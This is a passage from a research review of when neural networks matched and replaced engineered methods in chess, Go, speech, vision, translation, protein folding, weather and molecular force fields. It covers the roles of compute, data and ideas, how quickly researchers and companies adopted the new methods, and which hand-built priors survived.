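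*Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that a lack of compute would have held neural networks back even if the data had existed earlier. A later estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, cited by Gundlach and colleagues, gives some idea of how long. Between 2012 and 2019, better methods cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. If computers double in speed every two years, faster hardware would take about eleven years to provide the same gain. Someone with the methods of 2019 would therefore have had enough compute to match AlexNet around 2001, but no ImageNet to train on.

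Protein researchers had their data much earlier. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and by 2021 it held just over 180,000 structures of about 55,000 distinct proteins, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. Its growth also helped engineered methods. The review *Protein Data Bank* notes that this growth made prediction without a template possible for very small proteins.

AlphaFold 2 trained on about 132,000 structures but may have needed far fewer. OpenFold, a reproduction of AlphaFold 2, still reached high accuracy when retrained on much smaller sets, in some cases with as few as 1,000 structures. The Protein Data Bank had long held far more than 1,000, so a shortage of structures can hardly explain why hard proteins remained unsolved in 2016. The test doesn't rule out a shortage of other data, such as the sequences of related proteins.

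Learned weather models depend on the existing physical models for their data. Producing the ERA5 reanalysis required a good physical model and the computers to run it. Training a current network on an older, coarser reanalysis would show whether ERA5 was essential. Without such a test, it is hard to say whether the first serious attempts came in 2018 because of the data or because other fields had just shown how to train large networks.

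In self-play, only compute limits the amount of data, because the program generates its own games. Anyone with enough compute and the rules of Go could have produced such data at any time.

### A 1989 network with the methods of 2022

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from US postal codes. It had 9,760 weights, and training it on 7,291 small images took three days on a workstation. In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network to see how much modern methods would improve it. His version trained in 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection. The rebuilt network made 4.1% errors on the test images, compared with 5.0% in 1989.

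Karpathy then changed the training methods without enlarging the network. He trained it to give each digit a probability, used a modern procedure for adjusting the weights, and added copies of the images shifted by up to one pixel. He also added dropout and used a simpler formula for the artificial neurons. Separately, he tried about seven times as many training images.

| | Methods of 1989 | Methods of 2022 |
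|---|---|---|
| 7,291 training images | 4.1% errors | 1.6% errors |
| 50,000 training images | 2.7% errors | 1.25% errors |

The new methods removed about 60% of the errors, and the extra data alone removed about a third. LeCun's group could have used the new methods, since they would have lengthened training only from three days to about twelve. Karpathy had no separate set of images for choosing between methods, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

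The experiment also shows that compute, data and ideas are hard to separate. Shifting the images brought the largest single improvement, cutting mistakes on the 2,007 test images from 72 to 43. This idea works by creating extra data, and it took more compute because the network needed more than twice as many passes through the images to benefit. Karpathy concluded that further progress beyond this point in 1989 would have required a bigger computer. Several later ideas, such as the shortcut connections used in ResNet, matter mainly in much larger networks.

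### Ideas that need scale

Researchers usually measure the contribution of ideas as whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this with the way economists estimate technological progress. The method assumes that a good idea saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. One such estimate is that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

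Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from small language models to find where that gain came from. All the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM to the transformer, produced a combined gain of about 8 times. Multiplying their separate gains would have given almost 22 times, so some of the improvements overlap.

When they extrapolate to the training budgets of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 times, which is much closer to 22,000. Moving from the LSTM to an early transformer contributes a factor of 352, a better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes about 2.6. Only the first two factors depend on scale.

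The total is uncertain, because the largest transformer in the study had only 29 million weights and a small change in the exponent would change the result a great deal. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes 6,930 from the same research, presumably from another version. There may also be a better way to train large LSTMs that nobody has found. We can be more confident that the transformer was far more useful to people with large computers. If someone had invented it in the 1990s, it would probably have looked like a modest improvement or none at all.

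The measured speed of progress depends on which model is used as the baseline. Some newer transformers use only part of their network for each word, which makes them about twice as efficient as ordinary ones. That advantage stays constant as training budgets grow, but their advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year. This helps explain the wide range of published estimates of algorithmic progress, which *The Closing Window* (2026) puts at 3 to 60 times a year. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that ideas shared across developers improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the whole period studied, while compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold.

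### Which input came last

The table gives the most likely answer for each field. Most of these are judgements from indirect evidence.

| Field | Scarce last | Main reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Ideas | Stockfish's network ran on ordinary CPUs and took days to train | It would have cost more strength on slower computers |
| Go | Compute | Deeper networks learned more from the same kind of game records | KataGo soon needed a fiftieth of the compute |
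| Speech (scoring of sounds) | Compute | Networks did the same job in 1990 but were too small | Collections of transcribed speech also grew |
| Image classification | Data, until 2010 | Networks won two years after the challenge began | AlexNet also needed GPUs and dropout |
| Translation | Ideas | Better training methods later cut the data needed a hundredfold | Earlier networks were also too small |
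| Protein structure | Ideas | OpenFold learned from a small part of the databank | AlphaFold 2 also used far more compute than earlier systems |
| Weather | Unclear | Data, hardware and methods all became available within a few years | – |

Go also shows that computing power depends on spending as well as on better chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee Sedol as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. Chips had become about 100 times better in those twenty years, and DeepMind was willing to pay for about 75 times as many processors. With only as many processors as Deep Blue, it would have had to wait almost another twenty years for chips to improve enough at the same rate.

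The inputs also affect one another, which limits how far any table of this kind can be trusted. People find good training methods by running many experiments, and they can run more when computers are cheap. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. A shortage of compute can therefore delay a crossover first by keeping researchers from recognizing the right idea, and then by making it too expensive to use.

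## How fast did researchers and users follow?

Parity means only that one learned system matched the incumbent on a test. Researchers then have to change what they work on, and companies have to change what they sell. In the image recognition and translation contests, most teams switched within a year or two. The switch took longer in the wider literature, and its date varies by nearly two decades depending on what people count.

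### What people count

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contest entrants | Methods of teams competing on the same test | Few teams, all of them trying to win |
| Keywords | Papers with certain terms in the title or abstract | Authors may change their terms without changing their methods |
| Topic models | Papers that share many words with a topic a program has found | The total depends on where researchers set the threshold |
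| Citations | How often later papers refer to a method | Many authors cite methods they never use |
| Patents | Inventions that someone wants to protect | Patents often appear years after the work |
| Products | When a company changes what its users get | Companies rarely say how much of the old system remains |

A share usually tells us more than a total, because the whole field is growing. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over the long run, while computing resources doubled about every two. They explain the difference with a formula from economics:

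Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

In Douglas and Verstyuk's model, research output depends on the number of researchers and on computing power, which has an exponent of about a fifth. Doubling computing power therefore raises output by only about 15%, so output takes five doublings of computing power, or ten years, to double. They took the exponent from the share of US research companies' output that doesn't go to employees, rather than fitting it to the AI data. Their explanation leaves out growth in the number of researchers, which should have made output double sooner.

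AI patents have grown much faster since 2012, doubling roughly every two and a half to three years. That suggests companies responded to deep learning, but the patent counts don't separate learned methods from engineered ones.

### The adoption curve

New methods often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people are left to switch. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

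s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here s is the share of people or papers using the new method at time t, t₀ is the date when the share reaches one half, and r sets the speed. The ratio of users to non-users, s/(1 − s), equals e^(r(t − t₀)). This ratio is 1/9 when the share is 10% and 9 when it is 90%, so it grows 81-fold in between, which takes ln(81)/r, or about 4.4/r, years.

The move to large language models is a recent example from language research. It replaced one kind of learned method with another, so it isn't a crossover in the sense used here, but the yearly figures are unusually good. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, searched titles and abstracts for 90 terms connected with these models. The table gives the share of papers that matched at least one term at the leading language processing conferences ACL and EMNLP, at the machine learning conference ICLR, and in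 four AI categories of arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication.

| Year | ACL | EMNLP | ICLR | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 28% | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| 2023 | 42% | 56% | 16% | 20% |
| 2024 | 77% | 81% | 30% | 32% |

At ACL, the ratio of papers with these terms to papers without them rose from 0.40 in 2022 to 3.42 in 2024. That gives an r of about 1.08 per year, at which the share of papers with these terms would take about four years to grow from 10% to 90%. The EMNLP figures give about four and a half years.

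The curve fits the middle year badly, though, predicting a share of 54% at ACL in 2023 when the actual share was 42%. The estimated time for the full switch is 7.6 years based only on the change from 2022 to 2023, but 2.8 years based only on the next year's change. A smooth curve can't represent the effect of a sudden event like the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, shortly before papers for the 2023 conference were due, which may explain why the jump came in 2024.

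Contest entrants moved faster than this, in about one year for image recognition and two for translation.

### Five papers or 294

The total also depends heavily on what counts as a paper about large language models. Kostikova and colleagues' search found 294 ACL papers from 2022. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts only 5 papers that year with "large language models" as a topic and 447 in 2025, an almost ninetyfold increase. The broader search shows a fivefold increase in papers between 2022 and 2024. Its terms include older pretrained models and some general phrases, such as "commonsense reasoning", and Kostikova and colleagues warn that it doesn't strictly isolate work on large language models. The narrower count probably misses papers from 2022 that used such models under another name.

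Researchers also change where they publish. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), language researchers published about 80% of their papers at ACL and its sister venues from 2015 to 2020, but only 63% in 2025. The share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% to 31%. A count of papers only at ACL therefore covers a shrinking part of the field, and the researchers who left may differ from those who stayed.

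### When neural networks overtook symbolic AI

Two histories give very different dates for the older and larger change, from hand-written symbols and rules to neural networks. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) collected 65,522 "symbolic" papers, using search terms such as "expert system" and "Prolog", and 106,278 "connectionist" papers, using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning". They compared how many papers from each group other researchers cited over time. Symbolic work led from the early 1960s, and neural networks moved clearly ahead in the mid-1990s.

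Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, put the decisive change in 2013. They estimated publication rates for several machine learning techniques between 1993 and 2018. Neural networks had fallen out of favour by the early 2000s, then took off the year after AlexNet's victory.

The two dates are compatible because the histories compare neural networks with different methods. In the 1990s the main alternative to neural networks was other learned methods rather than expert systems. These included support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. Cardon and colleagues' search terms leave these methods out of both groups they compare. Their date is therefore closer to when hand-written rules declined in AI research, while Koch and Peterson's is closer to when deep networks prevailed over other kinds of learning.

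Neither date shows when learned methods became better at a particular task. In the mid-1990s, NeuroChess lost most of its games to GNU Chess. Cardon and colleagues also count "minimax" and "tree search" as symbolic terms, so a paper about a learned evaluation function inside an ordinary chess search could fall into either group or both.

A third study, *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018), measured how far deep learning spread in about 134,000 arXiv papers, mostly in computer science. The researchers used a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, rather than choosing keywords themselves. Two of the program's 28 topics concerned deep learning, and the researchers labelled a paper as deep learning if it contained enough of either topic's main words. The share of deep learning papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards.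 It rose in almost every branch of computer science, and computer vision had one of the largest increases.

A 15% share is far from a majority, but much of computer science concerns subjects such as logic and networks, where there may be no engineered predictor to replace. The total also depends on the threshold. Klinger and colleagues' main version found about 15,000 deep learning papers, while a stricter one found 1,604. They kept the larger set because a sample of papers from each looked equally relevant. An earlier keyword search had classified computer vision as outside deep learning, although it was one of deep learning's main uses.

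### How contests organised the switch

Koch and Peterson trace the speed of the later changes to a funding decision at DARPA. The agency wanted to return to speech recognition, but earlier projects had disappointed it. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager there, proposed a competition in which every group would transcribe the same unseen recordings. The group with the most accurate system would win the grant, and all the groups would have to share their methods.

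In the first contest, in 1987, a hidden Markov model from the company BBN narrowly beat the only other entrant, a rule-based system from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the next year, and the hidden Markov model beat the rules decisively. These results are the closest thing to a parity date for speech recognition's first switch, from rules to statistics. Carnegie Mellon was already developing its own hidden Markov recogniser, Sphinx, at the time. Koch and Peterson's account relies partly on interviews, including one with a scientist who helped build the winning system.

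Such contests then spread to other parts of AI. A record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main machine learning venues. Koch and Peterson argue that this made it safest for researchers to start from the current best method and improve it slightly. This would have protected engineered methods while they led, since a neural network that was still behind was hard to publish. Once a network held the record, the same incentive pushed researchers towards networks. That may help explain why, in fields with a shared contest, networks could take decades to match engineered methods and then replace them in two years.

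Koch and Peterson also found that publication on the other techniques stayed roughly level after 2013 while deep learning grew. A field can therefore switch mostly because newcomers choose the new method, even if many established researchers carry on as before.

### Researchers who kept to their old subjects

Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers through the change. All of them had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and the study tracked their papers there until 2022. For each year, a program scored how similar a researcher's new titles and abstracts were to their earlier ones, from 0 to 100. Researchers who had been successful before, or who worked in established teams, changed subjects more slowly.

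Before 2013, a paper's similarity to earlier work had no clear relation to how often it was cited. From 2013, a similarity score 10 points higher went with a citation ranking about two percentiles lower. It also went with about 0.3 more papers a year, so researchers who stayed with what they knew were not publishing less. In an interview for *La revanche des neurones*, the French version of Cardon and colleagues' history, a computer vision researcher recalled that AlexNet had wrecked ten years of cleverness and tuning. The people who had done that tuning had the most to lose by switching to learned methods.

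The citation penalty is small, and the full model explains only about 3% of the variation in citation rank. The calculation also leaves out about half of the researchers, who hadn't published often enough at the two conferences. Bao and colleagues checked whether this exclusion could explain the result and concluded that it couldn't. But the data can't show what the same researchers would have achieved if they had switched.

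### Pretrained models in the sciences

Outside AI, scientists mostly adopt learned methods by taking a model that someone else has trained. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 1,629 such "foundation models", which need a large investment to train but can then serve many purposes. The researchers read the sentences around each citation to see whether the citing paper had used the model, adapted it or only mentioned it. The share of all scientific papers that used or adapted a foundation model grew from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024.

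| Field | Share of papers using or adapting a foundation model, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Linguistics | 38% |
| Computer science | 19% |
| Engineering | 4.3% |
| All fields | 1.5% |

If the overall growth follows a logistic curve, r is about 0.4, and moving from 10% to 90% of papers would take about eleven years. This is a poor forecast because the formula assumes that every paper will eventually use such a model. Trišović and colleagues note that even microscopy, an essential tool, appears in only an estimated 36% of biomedical studies. With a lower ceiling, the same early growth would level off much sooner.

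Scientists also use old models. The average model was 3.3 years old when a linguistics or chemistry paper used it, and 6 years old when a physics paper did. By 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average model scientists were using. Cost probably explains part of this, and an older model may also be good enough. Vision models made up 62% of all use, and a biologist who wants to count cells in photographs may gain little from the newest network.

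Among natural scientists who already use deep learning, pretrained models are common but not yet the norm. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) identifies 4,656 natural science papers that use deep learning, of which 1,833 (39%) reused a pretrained model. That number has grown steadily since 2016. Most of these researchers trained the model further for their own task.

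Trišović and colleagues found that counting every paper that cited a foundation model would have overstated adoption by 160% over five years. Earlier estimates of AI use in science, made with various methods, ranged from 0.75% of papers in 2025 to 5.3% in 2021.

### AI-written papers and arXiv

Since about 2024, AI has also affected how many papers people write. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv reported that its monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more thin papers of narrow scope. It also announced a stopgap limit, in response to AI, of two papers a month per submitter from 1 October. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

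Using shares instead of totals doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose 100 teams use an old method and 100 use a new one, and each team writes one paper a year. If the teams using the new method start writing two papers each with AI, the new method's share rises from 50% to 67% without anyone switching. Counting research teams would be safer than counting papers. Klinger and colleagues' data end long before the recent surge, and Kostikova and colleagues' end in March 2025, so the surge could distort their results much less than it could distort a count made in 2026.

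### When users got the new systems

Papers also contain little information about use. Google put a neural acoustic model into Android's voice recognition in 2012, only a year after Seide, Li and Yu's results on phone calls, and had to change only one part of the recogniser to do so.

Google switched again in March 2019, when it released a recogniser made of a single network for dictation on its Pixel phones. Hybrids were still ahead on the LibriSpeech benchmark that year, but the network was small enough to run on the phone without an internet connection, an advantage that error rates don't measure.

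Machine translation changed just as quickly. Neural systems won several language directions of the WMT contest in 2016. That September Google began using a neural system for Chinese to English, and in November it switched Google Translate to neural translation between English and eight other languages. It switched more languages in batches, so for a while users got a neural or a phrase-based translation depending on the language they chose.

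A company that runs its own service can replace a model overnight and switch back if users complain. Public agencies with more at stake take longer. The European and US weather centres began using learned models daily about two years after those models matched engineered ones.

Adoption can be slower still in medicine. In late 2016 Google researchers reported that a network could detect diabetic eye disease in photographs about as accurately as eye doctors. The network would replace a doctor's judgement rather than an engineered method, but the delays would apply to either. The US Food and Drug Administration first authorised a device that makes this decision without a doctor in April 2018. Another company made the device and had tested it on 900 patients in ordinary clinics, because accuracy on stored photographs doesn't show whether clinic staff can take usable ones. American clinics got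 a specific billing code for such tests only in January 2021, more than four years after the Google result.

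## Which hand-built assumptions survived inside learned systems?

Learned methods seldom replaced engineered ones completely. Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation but kept the search, and most speech recognisers that no longer need a pronunciation dictionary still start from hand-designed measurements of sound. The networks themselves also contain assumptions that people chose before training, which researchers call *built-in priors*. Some of these priors disappeared as data and compute grew, but others are still part of the best systems in 2026.

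### How a prior saves data

A prior rules out some answers before training, so the program needs less data. Suppose a program must learn a yes-or-no label for each of the twelve hours on a clock face. There are 2¹², or 4,096, labellings. If the designer assumes that the pattern repeats every quarter turn, the labels at 12, 1 and 2 o'clock determine all the others, and only 2³, or 8, labellings remain. The program then needs three examples instead of twelve. But if the pattern doesn't repeat, the correct labelling isn't among the eight, and more data won't help.

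In theory, a symmetry with n rotations cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about n. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on a task much like the clock face, in which points lie on a ring and their class alternates around it n times. For values of n from 1 to 12, Adly recorded how many examples a tiny network needed to reach 80% accuracy, with and without the symmetry built in. The symmetric network's advantage should grow in proportion to n, giving a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes. Adly measured a slope of 1.28, but the more cautious of two confidence intervals runs from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with more closely spaced training sizes gave −0.82, so the experiment barely tests the predicted rate. It showed more clearly that a network with the wrong symmetry, which averaged over the same number of rotations but at the wrong angles, did worse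 than one with no symmetry at all.

### Priors in inputs, networks and outputs

The mel spectrogram, used in speech recognition, is a prior in the input. Its frequency bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. A common formula for their spacing is:

m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700)

Here f is the frequency in hertz and m is the pitch in mels. Going from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels, but going from 5,000 to 5,100 covers only 20. The designer assumes that small differences between high frequencies matter little for recognising speech. A network that takes the raw sound wave as input would have to learn this from recordings.

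Other priors, such as convolution, are part of the network's structure. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, assumes much less than convolution because it lets every item in the input draw on every other item, and the network learns how much. Even so, a transformer treats its input as an unordered set unless designers add information about position. This works for the atoms in a molecule, but language models need the position information because the order of words affects a sentence's meaning.

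Rotation is the best-studied symmetry. Turning a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and turns the forces on its atoms by the same angle. An *equivariant* network guarantees this for every rotation R:

f(R·x) = R·f(x)

Here x is the arrangement of atoms and f(x) is the predicted forces. The main alternative is *data augmentation*, in which an ordinary network trains on randomly rotated copies of its examples and learns the rule approximately.

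A hand-built assumption can also constrain a network's output. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, trained networks to predict how rigid objects move. The networks predict a movement for each small piece of an object's surface, and the program averages these movements and applies the result to the whole object, so no object can bend. This worked much better than predicting the position of every corner separately.

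### From AlphaFold 2 to SimpleFold

AlphaFold 2 learned to predict protein structures end-to-end, but its designers built a lot of biology and geometry into the network. It starts from an alignment, a table that lines up the protein's sequence with those of its relatives. Paired mutations in this table are evidence of which amino acids touch. The network also keeps a *pair representation*, a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids. *Triangle updates* revise each pair using the two pairs that complete a triangle with it. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, A and C can't be more than 11 apart. Separate predictions for the three pairs could easily break this rule. An equivariant module turns the result into positions in space.

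AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced that last module with an ordinary network that starts from random atom positions and refines them step by step. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes this change as the most notable case of a wider move from built-in symmetry to data augmentation, which can perform about as well on large datasets with simpler code and less computation.

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the remaining hand-built assumptions. The network, developed at Apple, consists of standard transformer blocks and learns to handle rotation by training on randomly rotated proteins.

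| Prior | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 | SimpleFold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignments | Yes | Yes, in a smaller role | No |
| Pair representation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Triangle updates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Built-in rotation | Yes | No | No |

SimpleFold is less accurate than AlphaFold 2, especially on hard proteins. On the TM-score, which rates the similarity of two structures from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.837 on a set of 183 proteins, compared with 0.863 for AlphaFold 2. On 70 harder proteins from the 2020 CASP contest, it averaged 0.720 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.845.

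Like SimpleFold, a third system called ESMFold replaces alignments with the output of ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, but it keeps the pair representation and triangle updates. ESMFold scored 0.853 on the first set and 0.701 on the second; SimpleFold did slightly worse on the first and slightly better on the second. SimpleFold had the advantage of about four times as many weights, but the result still suggests that AlphaFold 2's lead on hard proteins comes more from alignments than from triangle updates.

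Dropping the priors also made the network much larger. The biggest SimpleFold has 2.86 billion weights, compared with 95 million in AlphaFold 2. For a protein of 256 amino acids, one pass through SimpleFold takes about 1.4 trillion operations, while one through AlphaFold 2 takes about 31 trillion because its triangle updates require so much computation. But SimpleFold needs hundreds of passes to refine a structure. With the default of 500 passes, Wang and colleagues measured 37 seconds for a protein of that length, compared with 8 for AlphaFold 2. Their times matched only at 1,024 amino acids, where both took about 111 seconds.

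SimpleFold also learned partly from the designs it simplifies. It trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly 9 million structures predicted by earlier networks, mainly AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. It still starts from standard shapes for each amino acid, which a rule-based chemistry program supplies.

Most developers have kept triangle updates. *TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman and colleagues, October 2026) presents a faster way to compute triangular attention, one of the two kinds of triangle update. The computation needed for triangular attention grows with the cube of the input's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by eight. The new code also includes a faster version of the other kind of update. With it, OpenFold3, an open-source version of AlphaFold 3, trained up to 1.73 times as fast as with its own code. This much effort suggests that the people working on triangle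 updates don't expect to remove them soon.

### Built-in rotation with plenty of data

Comparisons between whole systems such as AlphaFold 2 and SimpleFold change many things at once. Brehmer and colleagues designed their experiment to isolate symmetry. They simulated scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide, and trained two transformers to predict the next positions from the two before. One was a standard transformer. The other was as similar as possible but had symmetry under rotations, reflections and shifts built in. They trained both with budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations and fitted the lowest loss (here the mean squared error of the positions) that each could reach with C operations:

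standard transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268

symmetric transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

The symmetric transformer had about half the loss of the standard one at every compute budget. According to the fitted formula, the standard transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its loss. The two fitted exponents are too close to tell apart statistically. If they were exact, the standard transformer's slightly steeper curve would cross the other at about 10²⁷ operations, 100 million times the largest budget in the experiment. A small change in either exponent would move that crossing point by many orders of magnitude or remove it.

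These budgets measure operations rather than time. The symmetric transformer used its chips less efficiently, and some runs could take up to ten times as long as others with the same number of operations. This could cancel most of the symmetric transformer's advantage in practice.

Brehmer and colleagues then fixed the compute and varied the amount of training data. The symmetric transformer's lead grew as data became scarcer, but the standard transformer closed the gap with augmentation and thousands of passes through the data. Adly's augmented network also matched the symmetric one exactly when it averaged its answers over all the rotations at test time. Augmentation can be slow, though. In *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026), augmented networks seemed to keep approaching the symmetric ones as training continued, but closing the gap completely would have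 taken extremely many passes through the data.

### Molecular force fields

Researchers have tested built-in rotational symmetry most thoroughly on force fields. A *force field* gives the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one, which a simulation needs to calculate how the atoms move. Quantum-mechanical calculations of these values are accurate but slow, while hand-written formulas are faster but crude. Researchers train learned force fields on quantum-mechanical results. In late 2025, the leading ones still relied mainly on equivariant networks, which have rotational symmetry built in, according to *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025).

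The strongest evidence for keeping the symmetry comes from Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025). They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures and measured how quickly each one's loss fell as compute grew.

| Network | Geometry built in | Exponent | Fall in loss with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
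| EGNN | Directions | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed angular patterns | 0.403 | 60% |

In this experiment, the advantage of symmetry grows with scale. The four networks also differ in other ways, but eSEN's own exponent rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it represent finer angular patterns. Penalising the unconstrained network for breaking the symmetry didn't improve its exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh know of no theory that explains such a large effect, given that rotation accounts for only three of the about 3n degrees of freedom in a molecule with n atoms.

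Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They compared an ordinary transformer with a billion weights to a 6-million-weight version of eSEN, using the same data and about the same training compute. The transformer's energy error was 118 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt), compared with 130 meV for eSEN. Its force error was about 40% higher, but it ran faster. Training on rotated copies of the data also made its predictions almost exactly consistent under rotation. In its early layers, attention dropped off at distances of 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of other networks cut off interactions by hand.

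These results are hard to reconcile with the exponents in the table. Both of Kreiman and colleagues' models used roughly 10²⁰ operations. If Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves are extended to that much compute, the unconstrained network's loss would be more than 20 times eSEN's. The extrapolation is long and the two teams measured errors differently, but the contrast suggests that the low exponent is specific to one unconstrained network. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because their training became unstable at larger sizes.

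In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) got even better results by dropping built-in rotational symmetry while keeping other priors. Their largest network, with 730 million weights, practically tied with eSEN at identifying stable materials on the benchmark Matbench Discovery. On SPICE, a collection of small molecules, a smaller version had the lowest energy error on all seven test sets and the lowest force error on five. It made three times as many passes through the SPICE data as eSEN, but each pass took less compute, so the total was probably about the same.

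### Why designers give up rotation first

Bigi and colleagues estimate how many altered copies of an example a network would need to learn each symmetry. They assume that energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström, and that the farthest atom that matters is 4 ångströms away. Covering a sphere of that radius takes 4π · 4² / 0.1², or about 20,000, squares of 0.1 by 0.1 ångström, so the network would need about 20,000 rotated copies.

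| Change that shouldn't affect the energy | Copies needed | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror reflection | 2 | Built in or learned |
| Rotation | About 20,000 | Built in or learned |
| Shifting all atoms | About a million in a small repeating crystal, otherwise unlimited | Built in |
| Relisting 30 neighbouring atoms in another order | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² | Built in |

A large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms at many angles, which makes rotation easier to learn than the count suggests. The last figure is also far too pessimistic a measure of what networks can learn. When Kreiman and colleagues gave their transformer an artificial order of atoms, the model learned to ignore that order almost completely, and shuffling the atoms changed its energy predictions by less than 5 meV on average.

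Energy conservation is harder to learn from examples. A force field conserves energy if its forces are the slopes of a single energy function. Designers can guarantee this by computing the forces from the predicted energy, but predicting them directly is two to three times as fast. Bigi and colleagues found that models that predict forces directly often did worse in simulations, even when their test errors were just as low. They recommend direct prediction mainly for a first stage of training, followed by a switch to computing forces from the predicted energy.

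### Scaffolding or a lasting advantage?

Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" suggests that hand-built assumptions help while data and compute are scarce but are better removed later. If so, a flexible network's error should fall faster with scale than a constrained network's and eventually drop below it. If an assumption instead keeps its advantage at every scale, the two error curves should run parallel or move apart.

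Results on built-in rotation are mixed. Brehmer and colleagues' curves are nearly parallel, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's move apart. AlphaFold 3 and the two large unconstrained force fields fit the scaffolding view better, although a tie at one budget doesn't show which curve is steeper. Larger budgets may explain part of the disagreement, and so may effort, because a simple network is easier to tune and runs on software that thousands of people have already optimised. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that exact symmetry can make training harder to get right and that developers' time in industry is often scarcer than compute. It calls for more side-by-side comparisons of augmentation and built-in symmetry.

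SimpleFold's gap to AlphaFold 2 on the hard CASP proteins shrank from 0.234 to 0.125 as the network grew thirtyfold. If another thirtyfold increase, to almost 90 billion weights, shrank the gap by the same proportion, it would still be about 0.07. Alignments therefore look like a lasting advantage at any size people are likely to train soon, though a better protein language model could change this without a larger folding network.

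Whether designers keep a prior seems to depend as much on the compute and programming effort it requires as on how hard it is to learn. Removing triangle updates saves a lot of compute, and removing equivariant layers makes a model easier to program. But a transformer can ignore the order of atoms with no extra compute or programming. Kreiman and colleagues showed that a network can learn to ignore this order from data, but they still advise building it in.

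## Where do engineered and classical methods still win?

In some fields, people have kept the whole engineered method rather than just a few of its assumptions. In others, an older kind of learned method still beats neural networks. In logic solving, neural networks haven't replaced the solver, but language models now write better versions of it.

### Neural networks against statistics and simulation

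The broadest evidence comes from *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026), which collects 2,507 comparisons from 268 papers in 27 scientific disciplines, dating from 2000 to early 2025. In each comparison, researchers tried two methods on the same task and reported some information about both performance and the amount of computing used.

Manso and colleagues sorted the methods into three families. "AI" covers neural networks, and "scientific computing" covers simulations and other methods built on equations. "Traditional statistics" covers methods that find patterns in data without a neural network, from simple regression to random forests. In 1,122 of the comparisons, a neural network replaced a method from the other two families.

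| Result for the network | Replacing statistics (825 cases) | Replacing scientific computing (297 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
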